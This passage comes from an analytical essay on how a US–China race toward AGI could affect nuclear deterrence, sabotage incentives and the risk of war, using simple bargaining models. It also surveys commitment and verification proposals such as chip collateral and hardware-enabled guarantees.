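Multiplying Delaney's estimates together gives about a 25% chance that MAIM would restrain the United States. The estimates also imply a 17% chance of a more dangerous outcome, in which China attacks and the United States does not back down. Even that might not lead to war, because China might use cyberattacks and the United States might carry on in better-protected data centres. Delaney's estimates are therefore compatible with Burdette and Demelash's view that war is unlikely. The estimates are one analyst's judgements, and there are no comparable events to check them against.

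### Sabotage as a prisoner's dilemma

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as players in a series of games. It starts with a single prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but both would do better if they cooperated. In Root's version, mutual cooperation brings the highest economic growth, but the players end up sabotaging each other.

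An example with invented numbers shows why. The table gives one state's payoff, and the other state faces the same choice.

| | Rival cooperates | Rival sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 5 | 0 |
| Sabotage | 6 | 3 |

A state gets 6 from sabotage instead of 5 from cooperation if its rival cooperates, and 3 instead of 0 if its rival chooses sabotage. Both states therefore choose sabotage and get 3 each, although they would get 5 each if both cooperated.

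Root then adds repeated play, the possibility of preemptive strikes, and "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, and finds that each makes the competition worse. Wonder weapons do so because they increase the reward for being the only one to race. The effect of repeated play is more surprising, because players who will meet again usually have a reason to cooperate.

The example suggests how repetition might fail to sustain cooperation. Suppose a wonder weapon raises the payoff from sabotaging a cooperative rival from 6 to 9, and one act of sabotage ends all future cooperation. A state will then cooperate only if it values the next round at least two thirds as much as this one, up from one third before. A δ of 0.95 easily meets that condition. But if each round also carries a greater than 30% chance of a breakthrough that ends the game for good, the state will value future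 cooperation too little to forgo sabotage now.

Some states might respond to the same pressure by rushing their own project instead of attacking a rival's. A Lowy Institute article argues that the fear of losing could lead the United States or China to launch an unfinished and unsafe AGI system to stop the other from deploying one first. A separate RAND report treats speeding up AGI development as a trade-off between the expected benefits of being first and the expected risks.

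These risks could also give both countries a reason to hold back. In Root's last model, the danger of misuse, loss of control or the spread of AGI to others builds up over time, which can create the conditions for cooperation. In the example, suppose that if either state fails to cooperate, both risk a disaster, with an expected loss of 5 each. If its rival cooperates, a state now gets 5 by cooperating and 4 by sabotaging, so it prefers to cooperate. But if its rival sabotages it, the state gets −5 by cooperating and −2 by sabotaging. It will therefore cooperate only if it thinks its rival is at least 75% likely to do the same.

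## Whether faster change makes nuclear war more likely

In the bargaining model, nuclear weapons discourage war by making it more destructive. If two governments expect a war to destroy at least half of what they are dividing, the cost threshold is at least 1. No power shift, first-strike advantage or uncertainty about strength can exceed that threshold.

Nuclear weapons also make relative strength matter less. If A were certain to win but the war would destroy nine tenths of the pie, A could expect only 0.1 from fighting, and B could keep as much as 0.9. North Korea is in roughly B's position. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Rodriguez, in an 80,000 Hours podcast recorded in November 2025, that the United States and South Korea together have a thousandfold economic advantage over North Korea but little ability to make it do things it strongly opposes.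 Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, applies the same reasoning to AI. Even if AGI brought a country enormous economic growth, the country couldn't safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

### When a nuclear-armed state would still attack

A power shift can still cause a war between nuclear powers if it also leaves one side unable to do much damage to the other. Suppose A will eventually be sure to win, and war would then destroy only a fraction d′ of the pie. B could keep at most d′ of every later pie, so a very patient B attacks when fighting now is worth more than that:

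(1 − p)(1 − d) > d′

For two evenly matched states (p = 0.5), this gives:

| Share of the pie that war would destroy now | B attacks only if a later war would destroy less than | Reduction in destruction this requires |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 70% | 15% | 79% |
| 90% | 5% | 94% |
| 99% | 0.5% | 99.5% |

If war would now destroy 90% of what the states are fighting over, technology would have to remove about 94% of that destruction to give B a reason to attack. Nearly all of B's ability to retaliate would therefore have to disappear.

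Even that may not be enough, because d′ includes the damage that A's own attack would do. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues in detail that AI could help a country disarm a nuclear rival. According to Pimpale, Cold War planners expected the fallout from even a perfect strike to kill tens of millions of people in the target country. Much more accurate missiles could carry smaller warheads, and Pimpale thinks the toll might then fall to tens of thousands. In the model, a lower toll makes the strike more threatening to B, because A would lose less by carrying it out.

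How much nuclear weapons deter also depends on how long the damage lasts. In the calculation above, war permanently destroys part of every future pie. In Fearon's 1995 model, war does one-off damage, which deters patient states less. Suppose a nuclear war would do B damage worth ten of today's pies, and that A's chance of winning will rise from 0.5 to 0.8. If δ is 0.95, all future pies are together worth 20 of today's. B's even chance of winning them is worth ten, no more than the damage, so B never fights. If δ is 0.99, all future pies are worth 100, and fighting now is worth 50 − 10 = 40 to B. By waiting, B could count on at most about 11, so it attacks.

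It's unclear which version fits nuclear war better. Bombed cities have recovered within a generation or two, but leaders who expect to lose their capital, much of their population and perhaps their own lives have little reason to treat the loss as temporary.

### How reliable a disarming strike must be

Strategists call an attack that destroys all of a rival's nuclear weapons before it can use them a "splendid first strike". Nobody could be certain that one would work, so d′ is an average of the damage from a successful strike and from a failed one, weighted by how likely each is. Suppose a successful strike would do almost no damage, but a failed one would lead to a war that destroyed 90% of the pie. For d′ to be below 5%, the strike's chance of success would have to be above 94%. If even a successful strike destroyed 2% of the pie, the chance would have to be about 97%.

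*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a similar condition from the attacker's side. If a strike succeeds with probability π, costs I to carry out and brings retaliation worth D if it fails, the attacker gains on average only if the prize is worth more than

(I + (1 − π)D)/π

If the attacker loses little from the strike itself, a strike with a 50% chance of success is worthwhile only if the prize is worth at least as much as everything that retaliation would destroy. With a 90% chance, the prize need only be worth a ninth as much, and with a 99% chance, about a hundredth.

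Strategists disagree about how much a strike that destroyed most of an arsenal would achieve. Winter-Levy says the dominant view among academics is that destroying 90% of Russia's or China's weapons would achieve little, because the remaining 10% could still devastate the United States. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, from the Japanese defence research institute NIDS, reports that some optimists go further, arguing that even a vulnerable arsenal deters strongly. But American policy has long favoured "damage limitation", on the grounds that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty.

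In the model, B has to guess which of these views A's leaders will hold in a crisis. If A openly plans for damage limitation, B has more reason to worry about a partial improvement in A's ability to disarm it, even if most scholars consider that improvement useless.

### Finding silos, submarines and mobile missiles

Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argue that technology was already making it harder for states to hide and protect their arsenals. (Counterforce means attacking an enemy's weapons instead of its cities.) Their clearest evidence is that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened missile silo in 1985 and about a 90% chance by 2017. These figures come from *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a Belfer Center brief based on their article.

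Even with this large improvement, an attacker would struggle to destroy every silo. If it fired one such warhead at each of 200 silos, about 20 silos would survive. With two warheads per silo, about two silos would survive, and the chance of destroying all 200 would be only 13% if misses were independent. Raising that chance to 98% would take four warheads per silo, or 800 in all. The defender might also launch its missiles when it detected the attack, before the warheads arrived.

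Submarines are harder to find than silos, which stay in one place. They hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and seawater blocks radar almost completely. Sound travels further, but the sea distorts it and adds a lot of background noise. Winter-Levy says nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide without detecting each other.

AI could help find submarines by combining faint signals from sonar, from detectors that measure a steel hull's effect on the Earth's magnetic field, and from satellites that can detect a submarine's wake. Together, these sensors might reveal submarines that none could find alone. Pimpale proposes a large constellation of radar satellites to look for wakes, and other satellites with lasers that might find even stationary submarines down to about 200 metres in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow the submarines, because the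 satellites would detect them only from time to time.

There is some precedent for tracking an enemy's missile submarines. Lieber and Press say that in some periods of the Cold War, the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea. Winter-Levy agrees that the US Navy was good at tracking them between the 1960s and the 1980s, but thinks it never came close to being able to disarm the Soviet Union. The United States also had advantages it wouldn't have against every rival. Soviet submarines were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Snyder and Pelopidas (2019), in *New Era or New Error?*, object that Lieber and Press give no technically valid basis for thinking American missile submarines are becoming vulnerable.

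An attacker also has to destroy all the submarines at nearly the same moment. If a country had ten at sea and an attacker had an independent 95% chance of destroying each, the attacker would have only a 60% chance of destroying all ten. According to Winter-Levy, a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. The defender can make the search harder by jamming sensors or playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Fearon relays a suggestion that a country worried about the safety of its missile submarines at sea could put them in a large lake, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal.

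Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks. AI could probably find these more easily than submarines, because governments already have many pictures of the trucks and more satellite data than human analysts can examine. Even without locating a truck exactly, AI could narrow the search enough for an attacker to bombard the whole area where the truck might be.

But trucks are also cheap to protect. Nikita Lalwani, who gave the interview with Winter-Levy, suggests using decoy vehicles, hanging netting over roads and, in a crisis, even attacking the satellites that watch them. A country could also drive its launchers faster, and none of these measures requires AI as good as the attacker's.

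Fearon thinks a disarming strike is too complex for anyone to be confident of success. Thousands of machines and people would have to work as planned in an operation that nobody could rehearse against the real target. Planners also couldn't learn from their mistakes, as they can when managing air traffic, because the strike would happen only once. AI could run simulations, but it would be hard to tell whether their forecasts were any good.

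The RAND researcher Edward Geist goes further and argues that no possible computer may be able to combine so many uncertain signals. Winter-Levy isn't sure about that. Separately, according to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Geist thinks AI may be a "fog of war machine" that makes military deception more effective. If AI helped defenders hide as much as it helped attackers search, better sensors would not make attackers more confident.

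### Disabling command systems

An attacker might instead try to stop the order to retaliate from reaching the weapons. The United States uses more than 150 systems to detect attacks, consult leaders and send orders. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that autonomous weapons could attack command systems and nuclear weapons especially quickly. Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to weaken retaliation and the hardest to assess, because outsiders don't know what flaws these secret networks contain.

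A cyberattack would probably only delay nuclear retaliation, so the attacker would still need to find and destroy the defender's weapons before the defender recovered. The attacker would also have to enter the defender's network in advance and stay hidden there. If the defender found the intruder, it might conclude that a nuclear attack was coming. The risk of discovery would also prevent the attacker from testing its software on the real network. It would have to use a replica, which would be only as accurate as its spies' information allowed.

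Some countries have prepared for the loss of their leaders. British missile submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may order retaliation. The commander opens it after judging that an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system, Dead Hand, to retaliate if its leadership was gone. Fearon adds that governments can keep the most important systems off outside networks and use printed tables of random codes. Even Pimpale thinks an outright takeover of warning systems is unlikely, though AI might find flaws that could confuse or delay them.

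### Shooting down the missiles that survive

An attacker with good missile defences wouldn't have to destroy every enemy weapon on the ground. But a defence of the whole United States would have to identify perhaps hundreds of missiles travelling at 20 times the speed of sound and hit them within about half an hour. The missiles can also release decoys that look like warheads. In November 2025, according to Winter-Levy, the United States was discussing spending around $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not an arsenal the size of Russia's.

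Pimpale argues that AI could make missile defence cheaper than attack. In an illustrative example, an interceptor costs $10 million and the missile it targets costs $1 million, so building more missiles is cheaper than intercepting them. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the rival still paid $1 million per missile, the defence would have the cost advantage. Pimpale expects that AI-assisted research could reduce the cost of military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s.

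However, the interceptor in this example becomes a hundred times cheaper. A tenfold reduction would only bring its price down to the missile's, and the defender would still need extra interceptors for decoys and misses.

The evidence for even a tenfold reduction in cost is incomplete. Pimpale cites the accounts of two American rocket companies, in which research, administration and sales make up roughly half to two thirds of spending. If AI made all of that free but didn't change the cost of production, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold reduction would also require large savings in components, testing and assembly. Pimpale gives reasons to expect some of these savings. For example, devices that help satellites find their orientation can cost over $100,000, although their parts may cost only a few thousand. But even with a cheaper design, a state would still have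 to build and launch tens of thousands of interceptors.

Even a perfect missile defence wouldn't stop nuclear weapons delivered by other means. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could travel thousands of miles to an enemy port. A government could also smuggle small nuclear devices into a rival's cities before a war. Fearon points out that smugglers move huge volumes of drugs despite great efforts to stop them. Deterrence could therefore survive missile defences, but hidden bombs would create other dangers because they are harder to guard and could go off by mistake.

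### Whether defenders can keep up

Pimpale and Fearon disagree most about how well a threatened state could adapt. Pimpale expects a country far behind in AI to struggle to build countermeasures quickly or cheaply enough. Fearon accepts that AGI could improve a first strike against an unchanged arsenal, but expects the threatened state to respond, as states have done throughout the nuclear age.

The speed of AI progress matters even if it doesn't change what the technology can eventually do. Suppose state A needs three years to learn to find all of state B's mobile launchers, and B needs two years to build enough decoys to hide them. If both start at the same time, B is never exposed. If AI lets A finish in six months while B still needs two years, B is exposed for a year and a half. Winter-Levy calls such periods windows of vulnerability.

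Decoys and netting are quick to make, but other parts of a nuclear arsenal change very slowly. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) notes that the United States began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020, expects to finish it in 2031, and plans to use the class until late this century. Even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. The three researchers, affiliated with the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, think the United States could probably always keep some way to retaliate by preparing a wide variety of weapons, including designs it developed but never deployed. They warn that these preparations could start a destabilising arms race.

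B also has to notice the danger before it can adapt. B could watch A launch thousands of satellites or interceptors, and would have years to respond. But B might not know that A had developed software to find launchers in pictures A was already collecting. A rapid software advance could therefore give A an advantage before B began to adapt. The advance would help A less if A needed years to test the software and train its forces before relying on it.

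Large arsenals have a better chance of surviving such a window than small ones. Lieber and Press expect the strongest countries to keep secure forces while weaker ones struggle. They oppose further cuts to nuclear arsenals because fewer weapons would give an attacker fewer targets. Fearon is confident about states that have arranged their forces well, but a poor country with few launchers may be unable to do so.

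Measures that protect retaliation can also make an accidental war more likely. A launcher that drives faster is more likely to crash. If a government lets junior officers fire when they lose contact with the capital, an enemy has less to gain by destroying the capital, but a broken radio could lead those officers to fire by mistake. Rendall and colleagues add that automated launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. AI could be calmer than a frightened leader, but it could also miss something that people would grasp intuitively, or an enemy could trick it.

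The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) similarly warns that AI may leave people less time to respond and make failures harder to deal with. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller considers it well supported by history that wars don't begin by accident. But that evidence comes from a world in which people usually had time to check an alarm.

### Attacking before a disarming capability is ready

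The prospect of a reliable disarming capability could lead to war even if nobody ever builds one. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* argues that if a technology would give its owner a clear reason to strike, some states might want to start a war before it was ready. For example, state B might attack while state A was still assembling its missile defence, because B could still retaliate then.

In the model, though, a full nuclear war now is worth only 0.05 to B, so B should first try almost anything else, such as building more missiles, attacking A's satellites or sabotaging A's project. Pimpale worries that building more missiles would stop working if each new silo cost B more than A had to spend to defeat it. If so, B would have to interfere with A's project early, and a cheap countermeasure that stopped working in a few years would only postpone the decision.

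*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) reports that in one war game about a race to superintelligence, players who fell behind regularly turned to direct military conflict. This suggests that people find the motive believable, but players don't risk their own cities, so how often they choose war is a poor guide to the probability of a real war.

A might also be tempted to strike while its advantage lasted, like a state about to lose a monopoly on AGI. Suppose A has half the pie, and would still have half after B restored its deterrent. A successful strike would give A the whole pie, and a failed one would leave it with a tenth. If A were very patient and cared only about its average share, it would strike if it thought the chance of success was above 44%.

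Few real leaders would accept a 56% chance of nuclear devastation in return for world dominance, so the assumption that states don't mind risk can fail badly when the losses are this large. The United States didn't attack the Soviet Union during its early nuclear monopoly, or later when it could track Soviet submarines. Fearon also thinks a premeditated first strike is unlikely, partly because he thinks leaders would rarely consider the gains worth the risk.

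LawAI concludes that whoever gets AGI first won't rule the world unless AGI weakens nuclear deterrence. But if it does, countries will take great risks to keep their ability to retaliate, which makes the race to AGI dangerous whoever wins.

### A limited strike that escalates

A government that would never choose nuclear war might still choose a small attack that could lead to one. Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction. Each side raises its bid by accepting more risk of nuclear war, or even by using a few nuclear weapons, until one gives way. A state losing on the battlefield can still outbid its opponent if it cares more about the outcome. Both sides might prefer any settlement to all-out war but keep bidding because each expects the other to stop.

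Mueller argues that American and Chinese nuclear weapons probably do much to deter large attacks on either country's AI industry. But there must be some level of attack below which neither would respond with nuclear weapons. Nobody can be sure where that level is, including the government that would have to decide, so an attacker trying to stay just below it might misjudge. The risk would also add up over repeated small attacks. If each had a 2% chance of leading to nuclear war, the chance that at least one of ten would do so is about 18%.

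Attacks on some targets are more likely to be misjudged. China might destroy a satellite to hide its mobile launchers, and the United States might think China was trying to blind it before an attack. If an intruder searched a command network for information, the defender couldn't easily tell whether the intruder also meant to shut the network down. A limited strike against a civilian data centre would be easier to interpret, unless the data centre also served the armed forces.

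The war might start over something other than AI. Mueller notes that in a war over Taiwan, either side might attack the other's AI industry to weaken it or put pressure on its government. *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict* (2016) argues that preventing nuclear use during conventional wars will be much harder than most analysts believe. In the model, a country losing such a war compares the risk of nuclear war with defeat rather than with a comfortable peace, so it may accept a higher risk than it would have before the fighting started.

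### A false belief that a rival is about to win

Even if Fearon is right about disarming strikes, Mueller's argument implies that a government might attack because it wrongly believed that its rival would soon be able to carry one out. This mistake is hard to correct because advances in software can be kept secret. The rival has no convincing way to show that it can't find the government's submarines, and describing the limits of its sensors would help those submarines avoid them.

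Suppose B has half the pie and thinks that A may soon be able to take nearly all of it. Fighting now is worth 0.05 to B, as before. B will attack only if it is more than about 90% sure that A will gain this ability, because at lower odds it expects to get more from peace. So in calm times a vague fear isn't enough to make B attack, and B would have time to look for more evidence.

A crisis is more dangerous because B may gain by striking first. If B could destroy part of A's arsenal, striking first might give it a 70% chance of winning and reduce the destruction to 60% of the pie. Attacking would then be worth 28% of the pie to B. B would prefer attacking to waiting if it thought A was more than 44% likely to be about to attack and leave it with nothing. A may know this and become more nervous, which gives B more reason to fear an attack.

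Fearon considers this kind of mutual fear a more likely cause of nuclear war than a planned attempt to disarm a rival, and Rendall and colleagues warn that even unjustified worries could make states "quick on the trigger". A faster AI race could add to the danger because leaders would have less experience with the technologies they were judging and would find it harder to dismiss a report that their rival had just made a breakthrough.

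Leaders might also doubt that AI can find all of an enemy's nuclear weapons. Lalwani imagines someone telling an American president that an AI system knows for certain where all of China's are. The president would probably not believe it. A Chinese leader should therefore doubt that the United States would act on such a claim, but might not want to stake China's survival on the president's judgement.

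### What numbers exist

Before considering how AI might cause or prevent war, *AI takeoff and nuclear war* suggests that a period of very fast AI progress might be as likely to reduce the risk of nuclear war tenfold as to increase it tenfold. This guess isn't based on data. If it is right, the expected risk would be about five times as high as before, because the average of a tenth and ten is about five. After considering the mechanisms, the essay concludes that the risk will rise, though it doesn't say by how much.

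Fearon calls a premeditated first strike unlikely, and Pimpale expects states' fear of losing their deterrent to raise the risk of war, but neither gives a probability. No nuclear power has ever tried to disarm another with a first strike, so a probability can't be calculated from past cases.

Estimating the risk from even a single route to nuclear war requires several judgements. The risk that a country attacks before its rival's disarming capability is ready depends on the chance that the rival comes close to such a capability, the chance that the threatened country can't adapt in time, and the chance that its leaders then choose war. Putting each chance at 10% gives a risk of 0.1%, while putting each at 30% gives 2.7%, which is 27 times as high. The historical record can't settle which estimate is right.

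## What could make promises credible while technology moves fast

A declining state compares war with the peace it expects, so it has less reason to attack if new technology would make it richer in peacetime. Patell and Guest point out, for example, that other countries would also benefit if the United States used powerful AI to help eradicate diseases. But nobody can enforce a promise to share such gains, so their effect depends on how far the declining state believes the promise.

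### How much trust growth can replace

Suppose states A and B are evenly matched and a war would destroy half the pie, so fighting now would get B a quarter of each year's pie on average. A is about to build an AI system that would let it take everything, but A promises to leave B half. B prefers peace if it thinks A is more than 50% likely to keep its word.

Now suppose the system would also make the pie ten times as large, and a war would permanently prevent this growth. Half of the larger pie is worth 5, so B needs only 5% confidence in A's promise. That figure is probably too low, because few governments would value ten times the wealth ten times as much. If B values wealth by its square root, like the risk-averse state in an earlier example, it needs about 16% confidence.

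However, a war might only delay the growth, because the winner could build the system afterwards. A very patient B could then hope to win the larger pie by fighting, so it would again need 50% confidence, as it would without growth. Growth also gives A more to gain from cheating, since B's half is now worth 5 instead of 0.5. A might be too rich by then to care about taking more, but B would have to trust A about that too.

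Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, writes that rewards for peace work best when they are ongoing, depend on good behaviour and leave little reason to break the agreement. Trade between two countries fits this description while both need it, but it would fit less well if AI let one of them make everything it wanted at home.

### Sharing or limiting the new strength

B also needs less trust if A never becomes strong enough to take everything. In the running example, war destroys a tenth of the pie and A's chance of winning will rise by 0.3. The threshold above which B has reason to attack is a rise of about 0.11, so A could remove that reason by giving up or sharing nearly two thirds of its new advantage. A would still gain, because it could insist on about 0.55 of the pie, whereas a war now is worth 0.45 to it. The old European practice of territorial compensation worked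 the same way.

For AI, the equivalent might be joint development or technology exchanges between American and Chinese firms, which Mueller lists among the possible ways to reassure a rival. He suggests that even an international project without China might reassure Beijing a little, if Beijing expected America's allies to restrain Washington. But he warns that sharing technology can make a rival both less suspicious and better able to attack.

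Patell and Guest mention two other proposals that would reduce the shift: keeping countries' AI capabilities in balance, and not building superintelligence at all. Both require each government to know roughly what the other is building.

### Promising restraint

Patell and Guest study a harder case, in which the United States acquires the new strength and has to convince others that it won't use that strength to threaten their survival. They call this strategy restraint and defend it as a way for the United States to avoid a very costly war. They note that during the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than victory.

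They identify two problems. The first, which they call the power shift problem, is that a penalty large enough to bind the United States today may be trivial once AI has made the country far richer and stronger. The second, the type shift problem, is that intentions change. Voters may choose a more aggressive leader, or a cautious leader may become ambitious once dominance is within reach.

Their formal model has three steps. State A, whose government may be restrained or aggressive, makes some kind of commitment. State B, which can't tell which kind of government A has, decides whether to attack. If B doesn't attack, A gains a decisive strategic advantage and chooses whether to use it. The table applies their results to invented numbers. Each state loses 10 if there is a war. If A uses its advantage, B loses 100, and A gains 50 if it is aggressive and nothing if it is restrained.

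| Commitment | When A pays | Example with AI | Does it restrain an aggressive A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks its promise | A public vow not to use AI against other countries' sovereignty | Yes, if breaking the vow would cost at least 50 |
| Sunk costs | Now, whatever it does later | Money spent on making AI models follow published rules | No |
| Instalment costs | Later, whatever it does | Continued spending on the same work | No |
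| Reducible costs | Now, but it recovers the money by keeping its promise | AI chips that another country holds as security | Yes, if it would lose at least 50 |
| Foreclosure guarantees | It gives up the option itself | AI that can't or won't help to subdue another country | Yes, if the guarantee holds |

Sunk costs can often show that a state is willing to fight. They fail here because an aggressive A gains more from avoiding an early war than a restrained A does. A restrained A would pay up to 10 to avoid that war, while an aggressive A would pay up to 60 because it would also keep its chance to gain 50 later. B therefore learns nothing from seeing A pay, and the money A has already spent doesn't affect what A will want to do next. Instalment costs fail for the same reason.

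When governments tie their hands, an aggressive government also makes the promise, but it would then lose too much by breaking it. B never learns which kind of government it faces, but it doesn't need to, because both kinds keep the promise.

In practice, a government commits itself to a promise by putting its reputation at risk if it breaks it. Patell and Guest doubt that this would be enough. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States gained from it, and other countries might no longer be able to punish the United States. They still think reputation would matter somewhat, since an American government might prefer being admired for its prosperity to ruling the world as a tyrant.

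Congress could make the consequences of breaking a promise more serious by requiring the president to consult it before any first strike. The wording would matter because an attack by AI-enabled weapons might involve no soldiers and be over in a day. An earlier bill covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or were likely to last, more than a week. Patell and Guest also warn that new rules for AI weapons could alarm rivals by leading them to think the United States was close to having such weapons.

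### Chips as security, and weapons with locks

Reducible costs don't depend on anyone's opinion of the United States. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep a large number of AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. This arrangement could last indefinitely, whereas a cash deposit returned on a fixed date would restrain the United States only until then.

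It is hard to say how many chips would be enough. In the example the United States would have to risk losing 50, but chips that are valuable today might be worth very little to a country with superintelligence. Patell and Guest propose adding to the deposit as the economy grows, or using something that AI can't make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. The United States might also be strong enough to take its property back by force, though it would have to do so before the host could destroy it.

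A foreclosure guarantee would avoid the question of price. Developers already publish documents, often called model specifications, that describe how they want an AI model to behave. They could add that the model should respect other countries' sovereignty. This would be easy and somewhat useful as a statement of intent, but it would have serious weaknesses as a guarantee. Developers can't yet make models refuse reliably, and anyone with a model's files can cheaply remove its training to refuse. A model that refused to design weapons might still make scientific discoveries that the army could use, or help build a successor without the same limits. Training a model to pass its limits on to every successor would be very difficult, and dangerous if the limits were badly chosen.

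Weapons could also have built-in limits, as with "active shields", which can fire only after an enemy attacks. Nuclear weapons already have electronic locks, but these prevent unauthorised use by individuals and don't restrict the military as a whole. Patell and Guest think it would be easier to make a missile that disables itself over a particular country, because it would only have to detect its location. A weapon that had to detect an attack could be fooled, and each government would push for a definition of attack that it secretly knew how to fake.

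Another possibility is automatic punishment, such as a switch that cuts the power to important military data centres if the United States strikes first. Similarly, under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, if a party reported a serious violation, United Nations sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A false alarm that shut down a country's military computers would do far more damage than one that restored sanctions.

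Patell and Guest call these mechanisms speculative and think it very unlikely that the United States would accept them today.

### How much reassurance is enough

These measures can work without persuading B completely. In the example, being subdued would be ten times as bad for B as fighting now, so B will accept up to a 10% risk of it. If B is sure that A will gain a decisive advantage, A has to convince B that there is at least a 90% chance A won't use that advantage to subdue it.

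Suppose instead that B sees a 50% chance that such an advantage is possible, a 60% chance that A will get it if so, and a 50% chance that A would then use it. The overall risk is 15%, which is still too high, but A now only has to lower the chance that it would use the advantage from 50% to 33%. Patell and Guest think real governments are likely to be uncertain in this way, and that several modest measures together might then be enough. Restraint therefore seems to help most when a rival is worried but undecided, and least when it has already concluded that it is about to lose everything.

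Long promises are harder to believe because intentions can change. If each American election carried a 5% chance of producing a government that would use the advantage, the total risk would be just under 10% after two elections and 14% after three. The promise would have to hold for as long as the advantage lasted, so rivals who expected to catch up within a few years would need to trust only the present government and perhaps the next.

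### Making an attack not worth the trouble

A state can also discourage attacks on its AI projects even if a rival doesn't trust it. Mueller describes three strategies: protecting the projects so that an attack is likely to fail, threatening to retaliate, and making peace more attractive to the rival.

These strategies work better together. Suppose secret sabotage would cost B 0.01 of a year's pie and bring it 0.4 if it worked. With a 60% chance of success, B expects to gain 0.24. Protection that halves this chance still leaves an expected gain of 0.12, far more than the sabotage costs. Mueller notes that protection does little to deter attacks that cost almost nothing.

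If B would lose 0.5 from A's retaliation, B would refrain from sabotage as long as it thought A had more than a 46% chance of identifying it as the attacker. The added protection would lower that threshold to 22%. If trade or shared technology also halved what B could gain from sabotage, the threshold would fall to 10%.

Each strategy has difficulties. A has to pay for protection in advance, and an attacker can look for whatever A has left exposed. American AI companies may resist slowing their work to guard against an attack they don't expect. Retaliation in kind might not deter a state that is behind, because it could accept losing its own AI projects if the leader lost better ones. Because protection also conflicts with deliberate vulnerability, Mueller favours measures that don't undermine the other strategies, such as spare capacity and better ways to identify attackers.

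He also advises governments that lead in AI not to exaggerate its military potential. In the model, this would reduce the power shift that the rival expects. But companies have an incentive to exaggerate, since dramatic predictions attract investors, and companies influence what people believe about AI more than the government does.

Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy combines this kind of resilience with defences against AI-enabled weapons. In the model, these defences would reduce the shift in power if the rival got the weapons first. The United States could start work on the defences without an agreement, but they are hard to plan because nobody knows what the weapons will be.

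Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. He accepts that they trust each other too little for promises to solve the problem, and his plan centres on resilience. Putting resilience first seems right, because a promise not to attack is easiest to believe when an attack would probably fail. He also wants the two governments to cooperate on shared dangers, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.

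### Why inspections are difficult

If B could check what A was building, it wouldn't have to rely on A's word. But inspectors who see enough to confirm that A is keeping an agreement may also learn how to attack A. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe write in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that earlier work by Vaynman and Andrew Coe identified this tension between transparency and security as a core problem for arms control.

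Inspections can themselves cause a dangerous shift in power if they expose too much. In the running example, suppose inspections would reveal enough about A's defences to raise B's chance of winning a war from 0.5 to 0.55. A could still keep about half the pie after letting the inspectors in, which is more than it could expect from fighting. If inspections would raise B's chance to 0.65, A could keep at most 0.415 by accepting them but could expect 0.45 from a war, so it would rather fight. A would prefer war whenever inspections would raise B's chance by more than about 11 percentage points, the same threshold as before.

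Nuclear inspections avoid this problem fairly well because they take place at a few specialised sites. A visit to a nuclear power plant shows little about a country's tanks or aircraft. Vaynman and Volpe argue that AI is much harder to inspect because civilian and military AI look almost the same and both are spread through the economy and the armed forces. They call this combination the "dead zone" for arms control. Inspectors would need to see a great deal to tell civilian and military AI apart, and much of what they saw would be secret.

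They expect AI to make other weapons harder to recognise too. A network of drones that monitors crops could quickly become one that looks for soldiers. A warship without a crew needs no cabins or life-support systems, so a cargo ship with AI navigation and hidden missile launchers might look like any other cargo ship.

### Checking chips

Some researchers hope to use the chips that run AI to verify agreements without exposing more than necessary. Patell and Guest draw on work by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, who in 2025 proposed six layers of verification for agreements on large AI projects. An adversary would have to confirm that the AI systems it knows about lack the forbidden abilities and that no secret systems exist. Ruling out secret systems might require tracking most of a country's large chip stocks.

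Another proposal, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, would build agreed limits into the chips themselves, which would then enforce them. This could support a promise of restraint or help keep countries' capabilities in balance. James Petrie and colleagues estimated in a 2025 report, cited by Patell and Guest, that the technology might take several years to develop.

Rapid progress makes chip tracking harder. If the computing power needed for a given ability keeps falling about sixfold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, after two years a secret data centre could produce a forbidden system with one thirty-sixth of the chips. Inspectors would have to search for much smaller sites, or governments would have to keep lowering the limit. An agreement that took several years to negotiate might be out of date by the time it took effect.

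### An AI cartel

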